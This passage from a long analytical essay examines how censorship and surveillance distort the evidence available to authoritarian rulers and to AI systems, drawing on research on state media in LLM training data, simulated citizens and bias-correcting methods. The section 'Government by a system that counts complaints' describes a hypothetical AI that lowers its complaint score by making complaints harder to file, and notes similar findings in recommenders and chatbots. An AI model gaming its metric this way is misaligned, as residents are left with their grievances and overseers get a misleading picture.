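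Censors may no longer need to collect the foreign posts themselves. Companies train large language models on text that includes Chinese writing from outside China's censored internet, so a censor who starts with such a model already has some of what Yang's model gained from Twitter. The authoritarian data problem may therefore be becoming less of an obstacle to censorship.

That would not solve the governor's problem, because even a system that recognised every complaint would find only the 50 that reached his office. The system could learn from foreign letters what a complaint looks like, but not what fraction of aggrieved residents dared to write.

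### One threat in ten thousand

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes an argument that would apply even if the training data were accurate. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the police act. With a lower cut-off, the police catch more real opponents but also more innocent people.

This choice is difficult because serious opponents are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a model that is 99% accurate in a population where one person in 10,000 is a genuine threat. A million people would include 100 threats and 999,900 others. If the model is right about 99% of each group, it flags 99 threats and 9,999 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged is a threat. In a country of 1.4 billion, it would flag about 14 million people.

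Raising the cut-off shortens the list but leaves out more of the people it is meant to include. The first row below is the case just described, and the other two use invented error rates.

| Share of threats and of others flagged | Threats caught | Threats missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |
| 80% and 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 50% and 0.01% | 50 | 50 | 100 |

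Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI can move this trade-off but not remove it. That is true, but how far AI moves it matters a great deal. A model that caught 95 of the 100 threats while flagging 100 innocent people would still make both kinds of error, but few autocrats would reject it.

The police also don't have to arrest everyone on the list. Suppose they check the 10,100 people with a second test, which is also right 99% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the first test's. That leaves 98 threats and about 100 innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that human checking creates a backlog, which is a fair objection when the list has 14 million names. And if both tests learned from what frightened people post, they will tend to be wrong about the same people, so the second will remove fewer mistakes than in this calculation.

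A ruler would also struggle to find out whether his model was 99% accurate. If the police detain a man because a model predicts he will organise a protest, they never learn whether he would have done it, just as a court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial. If officials then record him as a foiled organiser, the records will make the model look right.

The article's main case is China's "health code", a green, yellow or red status on people's phones that determined where they could go during the pandemic. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned some bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. In November, crowds in several cities demonstrated against the lockdowns, many holding blank sheets of paper, which had no words for the authorities to object to. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death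 sentence* notes that the movement had grown over months despite heavy online censorship and surveillance. On 7 December, the government relaxed its restrictions more than at any time since the pandemic began.

Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and then suddenly loosening "threshold whiplash". It is weak evidence about predicting dissent, because the codes were meant to sort people by their risk of infection, and the government had other reasons to reopen, including the economic strain the article itself mentions. The Henan case does illustrate how local officials can spoil a central government's data. Once officials there had used red codes against depositors, a red code no longer reliably meant that its holder might be infectious.

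### Cameras and unrest

Finding a known person in a crowd is much easier than predicting what millions of people will do. The police already have his photograph, and fear doesn't change his face, though he can cover it. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is useful for this, for filtering content with predictable features, and for sorting leads for human analysts.

Economists have found evidence that such systems help autocrats in practice. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines data on Chinese AI firms, government contracts and local unrest since the early 2010s. After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and the purchases reduced later unrest. Places that buy a lot of surveillance equipment differ from others in many ways, so simply comparing places could not have established the second result. The researchers therefore compared how much unrest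 followed weather that favoured protest, and found less where the police had bought more of the technology.

This is the best evidence for Harari's side of the dispute, and Yang's experiment doesn't contradict it. A camera can identify demonstrators even if a model fails to recognise new kinds of criticism, and many people who know about the camera will stay at home.

But rulers learn from protests where people are angry and often why, so they learn less when people stay at home. Like the governor's count of complaints, a fall in protests can't show whether the technology made people more content or only more careful.

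Deterrence also has limits. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, Iran installed AI-driven street cameras after the 2022 protests to detect women who broke the dress code, yet women continued to defy it, and in January 2026 millions of people demonstrated across all 31 provinces. The government survived by killing people, and it may have killed more than 30,000. This is compatible with the Chinese study, which measures an average effect on local unrest, most of it presumably small. Cameras may discourage a demonstration of 200 people, whom the police could identify and punish one by one, but do little to prevent a demonstration of a million.

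### What censors and companies can see

A second line of evidence comes from social media that a government monitors but does not fully silence. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (2017), the economists Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu analysed 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013. They found millions of posts about protests and even more that accused people of corruption. The protest posts helped predict particular events, and the accusations helped predict whom the authorities would later charge.

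People in an autocracy may volunteer a lot of information. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes China as keeping the internet as a source of information for the central government while preventing people from using it to free themselves. This arrangement carries risks for the ruler. Qin, Strömberg and Wu reported in 2024 that Weibo had also spread protests and strikes from city to city.

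Their first study covers unusually open years. In September 2013, China's highest courts announced that the author of a false post could go to prison if other users shared it 500 times. A model fitted to earlier posts would stay accurate only if people kept writing the same way, and the ruling gave them a reason not to. Accusations of corruption predict charges partly because investigators read the accusations, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that the accused was guiltier than officials nobody had accused.

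In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) examined an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company. They compared its decisions with those of human censors and found notable differences. They also tested how well it coped with disguised keywords and whether it treated calls for collective action differently from other political threats. They argue that its main strength is profiling users and categorising information on a large scale.

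Even if such a system censors imperfectly, as Yang's results suggest, it can still keep useful records on users. If it records that a user has mentioned labour disputes 30 times this year, the police may want to know that even if it misjudged several of the posts. But the records would cover only what users chose to post, so the system could not distinguish someone who had the same grievance but posted nothing from a contented citizen.

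### Data from people who say nothing

Private firms do much of this monitoring. *Outsourcing Surveillance* (Ong, Nie and Lee, 2026) draws on more than 3,000 procurement documents and a dozen interviews to show that the Chinese state pays them for several kinds of online surveillance. *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (2026) puts the industry's size at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. ChinaFile's *Message Control* explains that the Communist Party wants to learn what citizens think and deal with their main concerns without letting them see one another's complaints.

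In Kuran's terms, that would be ideal for a ruler. He would know how many people were discontented, while each of them still believed that few others were.

The firms that look for sensitive words also flood platforms with propaganda and suppress troublesome posts, which makes it harder to learn from those platforms what citizens think. Suppose residents write 1,000 posts about a hospital, 300 of them critical. A firm then removes 200 of the critical posts and adds 400 favourable ones. Now 100 of the 1,200 posts on the platform are critical, or about 8% instead of 30%.

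A firm that kept records of the posts it removed and added could use them to recover the 30%. The government can likewise keep copies of posts that are hidden from other citizens. But if a resident decides not to write again because the firm deleted his last post, there is nothing to copy. Censorship therefore deprives a ruler of much information only once people stop trying to speak.

The ruler might then turn to data that people produce without meaning to express an opinion, such as phone locations, purchases and bank transfers. These passive data can reveal a lot about living conditions. If a factory stops paying its workers, bank records will show it even if every worker is too frightened to complain.

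Opinions are harder to infer. Passive data resemble Hirschman's exit, which shows that something is wrong but not why. If people stop going to a state hospital, they may have lost trust in its doctors, found a cheaper clinic or heard that the police question patients there.

A model could learn to infer opinions from behaviour, but only with examples of people whose opinions the government already knew. Suppose half the population has a grievance, one aggrieved person in ten admits it to a pollster, and most of those who admit it are young and single. A model trained on phone records and the poll would learn to recognise young, single people with a grievance, because they make up most of the people labelled as aggrieved. It would rate an aggrieved mother of three as content, as she had told the pollster she was. Testing the model on other polled mothers would not reveal the error, because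 most aggrieved mothers would have told the pollster the same thing.

A list experiment, which estimates a group's opinion without exposing anyone's answer, could partly replace those labels. The government could sort people into groups by their phone records and run the experiment in each group. But each group would need about 1,000 respondents for even a rough estimate, so 100 groups would take 100,000.

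Secretly reading private messages might give a ruler better evidence than any of this, because people are more candid with friends. He could use what he learned to adjust a tax or dismiss an unpopular mayor without revealing how he knew. If he arrested people for their messages, others would notice and become more careful. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe citizens who move from public posts to private chats, adopt coded language or leave their phones at home. They also describe the "panopticon bluff", in which a government exaggerates its surveillance powers to frighten people into obedience. The bluff conflicts with learning what people think, because a government that wants honest messages needs people to believe that nobody is reading them.

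### Simulated citizens

Some researchers have tried polling language models instead of people. They describe a person to the model by details such as age, region, income and job, and tell it to answer a survey question as that person would. By repeating this with thousands of descriptions that together match a census, they can simulate an opinion poll in an afternoon. This may look like a way to learn what silenced citizens think, since nobody has to risk trouble with the police by answering.

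The results in free countries are mixed. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then answered a standard social survey as each person. Its answers matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later.

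Tianyi Peng and colleagues found much weaker agreement in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025). They ran 19 studies on Americans and on "digital twins", which simulated the same people using extensive personal data. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's averaged about 0.2, so the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation in people's answers. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's did.

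Too little variation in a simulation would be a serious defect for a ruler worried about revolution. In Kuran's society of ten, the average threshold is 47%, but the cascade depends on the first person, whose threshold is zero. Suppose a simulation got the average right but moved everyone's threshold halfway towards it. The lowest threshold would then be about 23%. Nobody would protest first, so the simulation would predict no revolution either before or after the second person's bad experience at the ministry.

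Both studies also used people who could answer honestly, whom an autocrat lacks. Park and colleagues built each simulation from two hours of open conversation. If a frightened person gave guarded answers in that interview, the simulation would repeat them. The autocrat could not easily tell that the simulation had failed. If it found 92% support for the Chinese Communist Party, the result would match polls that ask people directly. He would have to compare it with a list experiment to discover the problem, and if he could run a good list experiment, he would need the simulation less.

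*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) argues that Chinese models are unsuitable for evaluating their society's values because their training data contains censorship and propaganda. It infers this from the data's origins and does not test Chinese simulations against Chinese citizens. But researchers have since shown in some detail how such data affects a model's answers.

### State media in the training data

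The data problem was visible before chatbots existed. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared word embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with word embeddings trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. The two sets of embeddings associated very different adjectives with concepts such as democracy and freedom. Baidu Baike is also much larger, with more than 27 million entries compared with Wikipedia's 1.3 million, according to *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024).

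*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (Nature, May 2026), reports six studies. In the first, the researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for documents whose wording matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. They found 3.1 million, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

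AI companies might have filtered out text from state media before training their models. To check, the researchers gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, and the models completed 3% to 10% of them correctly. The models completed phrases from ordinary web text no more often, which suggests that any filtering was far from complete.

The researchers then tested whether the text could change a model's answers by continuing to train Llama-2-13b, a Meta model that anyone can modify, on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 articles, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that, in one example, the model called China an autocracy before the extra training, but afterwards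 denied this and called it a democracy. The researchers warn that text added at the end of training has more influence than the same text mixed in from the start, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect in commercial models.

Commercial models nevertheless show the pattern expected from the experiment. Nine people compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 75.3% of the time. If language had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. The researchers then studied 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, and found that answers in the local language favoured the government more where the press was less free. They found the same pattern with GPT-5.5 and 38 countries.

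The comparison between countries is correlational, as Waight and colleagues point out. People who write in Chinese may also like their government more than people who write about it in English, so a model's more favourable answers in Chinese could reflect a real difference of opinion. The training experiment shows that state media can make a model's answers more favourable, but it does not show how much of the difference in commercial models comes from state media and how much from sincere support. A ruler would want a simulated citizen to distinguish between the two.

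A ruler who consults a model about public opinion could receive his own newspapers' opinions as if they were the public's. Suppose a model learns about a pension reform from 90 favourable articles in state media and 10 posts by pensioners, 6 of them critical. Only 6% of the texts it learns from are critical, although 60% of the pensioners' posts are. If the model's simulated pensioners then welcome the reform, the ministry may publish more articles about its popularity, and the next model will learn from those too.

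A government could try to break this loop by leaving state media out of the training data. In the example, that would raise the critical share from 6% to 60%, but the new figure would describe only the pensioners who dared to write. In China, the government would also need to lift the restrictions on politically sensitive answers that its regulations require AI companies to impose. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) treats these restrictions as separate from the bias that models absorb from text. A ministry could presumably order an unrestricted version for its own use, but that version would contain no more information about the silent pensioners than the public one.

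Language models built abroad would not necessarily be better informed. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026) finds that models' judgements of political figures vary with the language of the question and the region where a company built the model. An American model asked to impersonate a retired miner in Shanxi may therefore combine Chinese state media with American opinions of China. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembles 118 million state media articles and identifies such material in training data in 114 languages. It also examines how models' answers change when they look up these sources before responding. A model that simulates a citizen and can look up current news could repeat that day's official line even if its developers had carefully filtered the training data.

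## Is suppressed dissent the same problem as a missing label?

A model trained on state media can't recover the opinions of pensioners who never dared to write, just as a lender's records can't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid. This similarity doesn't prove that governments and learning systems have the same problem in every respect. The table pairs four kinds of political evidence with their closest equivalents in machine learning.

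| In politics | In machine learning | What they share | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned protest | Refused loan | The decision prevents the event that would have gone on record | Exact for the protest, loose for the grievance behind it |
| Feigned loyalty | Behaviour changed by prediction | People respond to a rule, and their response becomes the record | Exact for what people say, loose for what they think |
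| Officials' reports | Discovered incidents | The authority's own staff supply the records | Loose |
| Unprompted complaint | Reported incident | Someone outside the authority starts the record | Exact |

The notation for selective labels fits a banned protest. Let Y\* be the number of people who would have marched, and let Z be 1 if the government allows the march and 0 if it bans it. If the ban holds, the recorded turnout is 0 whatever Y\* was. The notation fits less well if the government wants to know about the grievance behind the march, because the would-be marchers already have that grievance, whereas a refused loan applicant's repayment never happens. A list experiment may reveal how common the grievance is.

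The government knows less than the lender about how much feedback it is missing. A lender knows how many applicants it refused, so it can calculate the most their missing outcomes could change its overall repayment rate. A government can count the marches it banned but not the ones people were too frightened to plan, so it can't calculate a similar limit for the missing protests.

Feigned loyalty fits the theory of performative prediction if θ is the government's rule for punishing people and D(θ) is what people say in public under that rule. Kaasik (2022), in *On the Attitudes of Residents of the Estonian SSR*, describes Soviet citizens as living a double life, thinking one thing and telling the outside world another. They resemble credit applicants who improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay, rather than the drivers who heard a traffic forecast and actually left the road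 clear.

Officials' reports are the weakest match for the missing-label problem. In the urn model, an officer records every crime he finds, and the loop arises only from where the system sends him. The officials Pan and Chen studied left out complaints they had seen. Leaked emails from one Chinese prefecture, covering 3,423 online complaints from 2012 to 2014, show that the prefecture was less likely to report wrongdoing in counties whose leaders had work or birthplace ties to its own. Sending these officials more complaints would not correct their reports the way sending an officer to the other district would correct the urn model's records.

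An unprompted complaint and a reported incident are the same kind of record. Both are useful because they don't depend on where the authority chose to look, which is why giving even modest weight to residents' reports kept the Oakland patrols from increasingly concentrating on the same neighborhoods. Both also fail when people become afraid to make them.

### A ruler may prefer silence

A lender would like to know which refused applicants would have repaid, but a ruler may care more about preventing a protest than about knowing who would have joined it. If, as Sonin argues, rulers knowingly sacrifice information to stay in power, the loss is an accepted part of repression, like paying the police, and not evidence of a mistake.

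Rulers who suppress public dissent can also lose less information by encouraging private complaint. Dimitrov (2014) argues in *What the Party Wanted to Know* that citizens' complaints were the main way the leaders of communist Bulgaria learned what people thought of how the country was run. The leaders used them to find failing policies, track corruption and judge how far people trusted the regime. His evidence includes about 2,000 party files found during repairs to the state archive in Sofia.

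According to *The Case of the Soviet Union During the Brezhnev Era*, the Soviet government under Leonid Brezhnev used three sources of information about its citizens. The KGB tracked dissent, opinion polls measured general satisfaction, and letters of complaint showed what people wanted the state to give them. None was enough alone, but the article argues that the leadership learned a surprising amount from the three together.

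The objection shows that repression isn't always an error by the ruler's own standards. But it doesn't distinguish the ruler from the lender, who also willingly accepts losing information in order to avoid defaults, and both lose the evidence regardless of motive.

The harder question for a lender or a ruler is whether losing the information is worth it. A lender can find out by making a few test loans. A ruler who has silenced his critics has also silenced many of the people who could tell him what harm the silence does. Mao's government did not choose to accept the famine of the Great Leap Forward in exchange for quiet. Bulgarian and Soviet leaders took trouble over complaints, which suggests that they thought the missing information was valuable.

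### Dissenters are not a random sample

Even in a free country, people choose whether to complain, so a government that heard every complaint could still misjudge what its citizens want. Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady surveyed more than 15,000 Americans for *Voice and Equality* (1995) and interviewed 2,517 of them at length. They report in The American Prospect that people with family incomes below $15,000 made up 19% of the sample but accounted for 12% of protests, 12% of contacts with officials and 2% of the money given to campaigns.

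When they wrote or spoke to officials, people with low incomes and little education were also more than twice as likely as the well-off to raise basic needs such as jobs, housing and health, but they each sent less than a quarter as many messages. As a result, officials received more messages from well-off people who wanted to cut social programmes than from poor people who wanted to expand them.

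An opinion poll could miss this difference. Verba (2003), in *Would the Dream of Political Equality Turn out to Be a Nightmare?*, notes that voters and non-voters give similar answers to standard policy questions, but active and inactive citizens differ much more in their needs. Even protesters were less likely than the general public to receive benefits reserved for the poor. A pollster who asks everyone about taxes may find broad agreement and never learn that inactive citizens would have brought up rent.

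Unequal voice may affect what governments do. Jan Leighley and Jennifer Oser compared Americans' policy preferences with votes in Congress and, according to American University, found that the votes matched the preferences of politically active people more closely. (The match alone doesn't show that activity caused it, because members of Congress may simply have more in common with active people.)

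None of this makes dissent useless as evidence, just as a lender doesn't discard its loan records because borrowers aren't a random sample of applicants. If an analyst knows how the sample is skewed, he can adjust for it. Suppose 100 people contact an official, 12 of them poor, and that 6 of the poor and 11 of the other 88 ask about housing. That is 17% of his callers. If 19% of the population is poor, the adjusted figure is

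0.19 × 6/12 + 0.81 × 11/88 ≈ 20%.

The adjustment assumes that poor people who call have the same concerns as poor people who don't. It also works better if the skew changes slowly, as it seems to in the United States. According to the SSRC's *Unequal Political Voice in the New American Gilded Age*, turnout rose with social and economic status in all 16 presidential elections from 1952 to 2012. But repression can change the skew within a week, as the governor's arrests did.

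Sometimes the complaints themselves reveal how many people are silent. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used repeated reports of the same problem, such as a fallen tree, to estimate how quickly residents report. The first report shows that the tree has fallen. If the city then counts later reports until someone inspects the tree, the estimated reporting rate is

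number of later reports ÷ total days of counting.

Suppose a group of fallen trees in one neighbourhood draws 30 repeat reports over a combined 60 days. That is one report every two days, so a tree there probably lies for about two days before anyone reports it. If trees elsewhere draw 10 repeat reports in the same total time, the average delay is six days. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg found that some neighbourhoods do report three times as quickly as others. They also proved that without the repeat reports, an analyst couldn't tell a neighbourhood with few problems from one whose residents seldom report them.

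Inspections provide a separate check on residents' reports. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) combined 9.6 million reports with about a million inspection ratings. It left out inspections that followed a complaint, because they would have been concentrated in the places that complain most. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) says the combined data show that richer neighbourhoods report problems at higher rates.

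Repeated reports work as a measure because many people can see the same tree and reporting it is safe. When an official asks someone for a bribe, that person may be the only one who can report it. If the police arrest the first resident to report a dry well, later reports will reflect how willing people are to complain after an arrest, but the city needs to know how willing they were before it.

Self-selection can also be informative. LaGina Gause studied American protests from 1983 to 1996. According to PoliSciData's summary, she found that legislators gave disproportionate support to groups with few resources after those groups protested. One explanation is that protesting is harder for such groups, so it shows how much they care. A ruler could similarly infer that 50 people who protest despite the threat of prison represent more anger than 50 who protest freely. But he would need to know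 how much the threat had deterred everyone else.

### Some disputes have no outcome to record

A loan produces a label because the borrower either repays or doesn't. But if residents disagree about whether a town should spend its money on a temple or a clinic, later events may never prove either side right. The government then has no label to lose, so the comparison with selective labels seems to fail.

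Much dissent is about matters of fact, such as wells, bribes and harvests, and suppressing it is the same problem as a missing label. The comparison holds only in part for disputes about aims. Fear can hide the number of residents who want a clinic, but even a perfect count of opinions wouldn't settle whether the town ought to build one.

Some defenders of democracy think that voting can find correct answers to political questions. Their best-known argument is Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right. But a dissenter who accepts this reasoning should conclude after the vote that he was probably wrong and stop objecting. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* criticises theories that give correctness this much weight, because they tend to treat lasting dissent as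 error even though it may help people understand a question better.

In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson prefers John Dewey's view that a policy is an experiment. People try it, live with the results, and use elections and protests to report what went wrong. Her main case is community forestry in South Asia, where men ran most of the groups that restricted access to the forest. Women gathered much of the firewood, so they knew the forest and the effects of the rules, but they had little say in making them.

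Dewey's view answers the objection better than Condorcet's does. People who start out disagreeing about aims may still learn, by living under a policy, that they don't like what they asked for. If the test of a policy is the considered judgement of the people it affects, a government that silences them removes the only record of how its experiment turned out.

Disputes about aims also arise in machine learning, over which label to use. Suppose a borrower repays his loan by selling the tools he needs for work, and the lender records the loan as a success. If the borrower says the loan ruined him, he is objecting to repayment as the measure of a good loan. The record of his repayment is accurate, and collecting more repayment records would not settle his objection.

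### Dissent gives reasons

Dissent differs from a repayment record in that critics try to persuade people. *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy* contrasts theories of democracy that add up people's preferences with theories in which public discussion matters because it changes preferences and beliefs. If dissent works by persuasion, treating it as a measurement leaves out most of its effect.

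John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He writes that people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, but "not by experience alone", because they need discussion to interpret the experience. Silencing an opinion deprives people of the chance to correct an error if the opinion is true, and of a clearer understanding of why they are right if it is false.

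A reason can be valuable even if it doesn't come from a representative sample. Suppose 999 residents support the governor's new reservoir and one geologist objects that it will stand on porous rock. She would account for 0.1% of the answers in a poll. If she is right, her objection matters more than all the other answers, and a government that surveyed everyone accurately without letting anyone explain their answer would miss it.

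The mathematics of performative prediction can't represent the difference between persuasion and intimidation. If support for the reservoir falls from 60% to 40%, D(θ) changes by the same amount whether the geologist convinced people or the police threatened them. The theory is therefore incomplete as an account of politics.

Still, the comparison is mistaken only if someone claims that a government loses only information when it silences people. Lenders also lose reasons when applicants can't appeal. A refused applicant who can appeal may show that the lender confused him with someone of the same name, which explains an error that more repayment data might never reveal.

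Mill also considered the objection that governments have to act on beliefs that may be wrong, or they could never tax anyone or fight a war. He agreed that they must act, but he saw a great difference between presuming that an opinion is true because nobody has refuted it, despite every opportunity, and assuming that it is true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. The lender that refuses an applicant acts on a belief and loses the chance to test it as a side effect, while a censor sets out to prevent the test.

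### A right that does not depend on usefulness

If people had a right to dissent only because dissent is informative, a government could ban any dissent from which it learned nothing new, such as the thousandth letter about the same dry well. It could ban more as its surveys improved. Mill would reply that even a false or familiar opinion keeps people thinking about why they hold their own, but this still defends dissent only as useful, and some letters may not have that effect.

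Others defend dissent without relying on what anyone learns from it. Verba argues that an equal political voice has value in itself because it gives people the standing of citizens who share control over their lives. He observes that people who place little value on the right to vote have almost always had it. Festenstein's *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy?* describes a broad group of critics, including followers of Hannah Arendt and John Rawls, who want to keep politics separate from questions of truth and knowledge.

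Mill's position is harder to classify. He calls the power to silence opinion illegitimate in itself, and says that mankind has no more right to silence one person than that person has to silence mankind. But he also says the special evil of silencing an opinion is what everyone else loses by not hearing it.

The argument from standing better protects dissent that is repetitive, mistaken or already familiar to the government. A ruler who doesn't care about his subjects' rights might accept the argument from information, but he could still conclude that a secret survey would serve him just as well.

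### Government by a system that counts complaints

Suppose an AI system runs a city's services and its complaints office, and the city scores the system by how few complaints residents make. Of 1,000 residents, 300 have a grievance and half of those complain. With this month's budget, the system can either make repairs that satisfy 100 people or introduce a longer complaint form that requires proof of identity.

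| | Residents with a grievance | Share who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 300 | one half | 150 |
| Repairs | 200 | one half | 100 |
| Longer form | 300 | one fifth | 60 |

The longer form wins, though nobody is better off. The system needs no wish to silence anyone, and a city could reach the same result without AI by paying its managers according to complaints. For an AI system to do this, several things must be true:

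- Its score depends on something that residents can withhold, such as complaints or candid answers to a survey.
- It can take actions that make complaining harder or more dangerous.
- Those actions improve the score more cheaply than removing grievances does.
- Its training allows it to discover this, by trial and error or by planning.
- Nobody who learns about the grievances in some other way corrects the score.

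Krueger et al. and Carroll et al. make the general argument about recommenders, and Williams et al. found similar behaviour in chatbots, but none of these experiments tested a government. In a small test by Krueger et al., ordinary training on immediate results did not produce the behaviour. Such training wouldn't protect this city, because the longer form reduces complaints in the same month the system introduces it.

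A designer could avoid the problem by scoring the system on hospital waiting times or household incomes, which don't improve when people keep quiet. Harari's argument that AI can make centralised government more effective is strongest for measures like these. But someone has to choose the measures, and residents may disagree with the choice. Mill pointed out that whether an opinion is useful is itself a matter of opinion, which people must be free to dispute, and the same applies to a government's definition of success.

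Replacing complaints with an anonymous survey would help if residents were hiding their views, but not if the system also controlled what they knew. People who have never heard of a better hospital may sincerely report that they are content with theirs. Research on China described by the China Leadership Monitor found that people showed little demand for uncensored information until researchers gave them access to it.

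Some proposals avoid a contentment score. In 2018, the physicist César Hidalgo suggested giving each citizen a software agent that would learn their views and vote on laws for them. Such an agent wouldn't be rewarded for reducing complaints, but it could learn only from what its owner was willing to reveal. Where people are afraid to speak, it would have the same weakness as simulated citizens.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argues that government by algorithm may lose its legitimacy if people can't take part in its decisions or understand them, however good those decisions are. His objection would apply even to a system with complete information about people's grievances. If a city's system repaired every well before anyone complained, the city wouldn't need dissent to find out what was broken, but residents would still have no way to refuse a repair they didn't want.

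## How can a system or a government keep evidence that its own actions have not distorted?

A decision-maker that knows how its own choices affected its records can sometimes correct them with arithmetic. Suppose an officer patrols district A for 90 days and district B for 10, and finds a crime on one day in five in each. His log will show about 18 crimes in A and 2 in B. If he divides each number by the share of days he spent there, he gets 18/0.9 = 20 for A and 2/0.1 = 20 for B, so the two districts have the same amount of crime.

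### Weighting the records

This is the *Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952 for surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others. It estimates a total by adding up

y / p

over all the records, where y is the recorded amount and p is the chance that the event had of reaching the records. The estimate is right on average, because an event with one chance in ten of being on record counts as ten when it is there and as nothing when it isn't.

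The estimate for a rarely visited district is noisy. B's figure of 20 is based on two crimes, so one more or one fewer would change it by 10. Its typical error is about 13, compared with 4 for A. If the officer went to B on only one day in 100, he would usually find nothing and estimate zero, but one time in five he would find a crime and estimate 100.

Ensign and colleagues correct the inputs to predictive policing with a version of this method that discards records instead of scaling them up. If patrols go to district A 90% of the time, the police discard 90% of the incidents that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in district B. In the example, this leaves an average of 1.8 incidents in each district.

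In the urn model, the officer who discovers a crime draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball's colour differs from the first. If A's share of the balls is a, and the crime rates are λ_A and λ_B, the chances of adding a ball on a given day are

- a × λ_A × (1 − a) for district A, and
- (1 − a) × λ_B × a for district B.

Both contain a × (1 − a), so new balls arrive in proportion to the true crime rates whatever is already in the urn. (With more than two districts, the chance of keeping a record has to be inversely proportional to the district's share of patrols.)

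A police force could use this filter without changing its forecasting software. When Ensign and colleagues used it to filter the data entering PredPol's algorithm in their Oakland simulation, the busier district's share of patrols fluctuated noisily around the correct 56.7%. They filtered only the incidents that patrols discovered, since residents' reports did not depend on the patrols. The filter wastes data, discarding more than 16 of the 20 records in the example above.

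Neither version works for a district that officers never visit, because there are no records to weight, and dividing zero recorded crimes by a zero chance of finding them gives no answer. Such a district violates the overlap condition. So does any strict cut-off, whether the police patrol only the 20 highest-ranked boxes on a map or a lender refuses everyone below a certain score.

Weighting also can't correct for changes in behaviour, such as crimes that the officer's presence prevents. Suppose frequent patrols in A deter half the crime there, so the officer finds a crime on only one day in ten. He logs 9 crimes and correctly weights them to 10 to allow for how often he looked. If he concludes that A needs fewer patrols than B and moves to B, crime in A may go back up to 20.

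The governor couldn't have weighted his complaints either. The police can look up how often they visited a district because they decided that themselves, but the governor didn't know what share of aggrieved residents complained.

### Paying to learn

A decision-maker can create overlap through *exploration*, which means taking some actions to learn from the results rather than because they look best. The hypothetical lender, which earns 40 when a borrower repays and loses 60 when one defaults, could explore by randomly approving 50 of the 1,000 applicants it would otherwise refuse each month.

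If only half of the refused applicants would repay, these loans lose about 500 a month. If 70% would, the loans earn about 500 and show that lending to the other 950 could earn 9,500 more. One month's results could still mislead the lender. In a sample of 50, a group with a 70% repayment rate has about a 5% chance of falling below the break-even rate of 60%, and a group with a 50% rate has about a 10% chance of reaching it. But the random approvals continue, so the lender keeps collecting evidence after an unlucky month, unlike the lender that gave up after five loans.

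Real exploration can cost much more. *Data Science for Business* (2013), by Foster Provost and Tom Fawcett, describes how Signet Bank offered credit-card terms to customers at random to learn which combinations were profitable. The share of balances that customers failed to pay rose from 2.9% to almost 6%, and the losses lasted several years. The business later became Capital One, one of the largest American card issuers. Textbooks rarely describe the banks that tried this and failed, so the story is better evidence of what exploration can cost than of what it usually earns.

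Exploration does less harm on websites, because an unwanted article wastes only a little of a reader's time. Lihong Li and colleagues (2011) used records of visits to Yahoo's front page in which the site had picked a news article at random. To test a new algorithm, they kept only the visits in which it would have picked the article that the visitor actually saw. With 20 articles to choose from, this leaves about one visit in 20, but those visits test the algorithm fairly, unlike ordinary click records.

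A test like this measures what visitors want now, but not whether the site has changed what they want. To measure that, a platform needs some people its recommender has not influenced. It could randomly assign 1% of new users to a feed that ignores their clicks and keep them there. Suppose that after a year it briefly shows everyone cooking and chess videos equally prominently. If cooking gets 80% of ordinary users' clicks but 50% of the separate group's, the recommender probably caused the difference.

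The comparison group has to consist of new users, because in the experiment on X, people kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to. Even new users are not fully isolated from the recommender, since their friends use the ordinary feed and video makers adapt their work to it. The comparison will miss any influence that reaches both groups.

### Random tax audits

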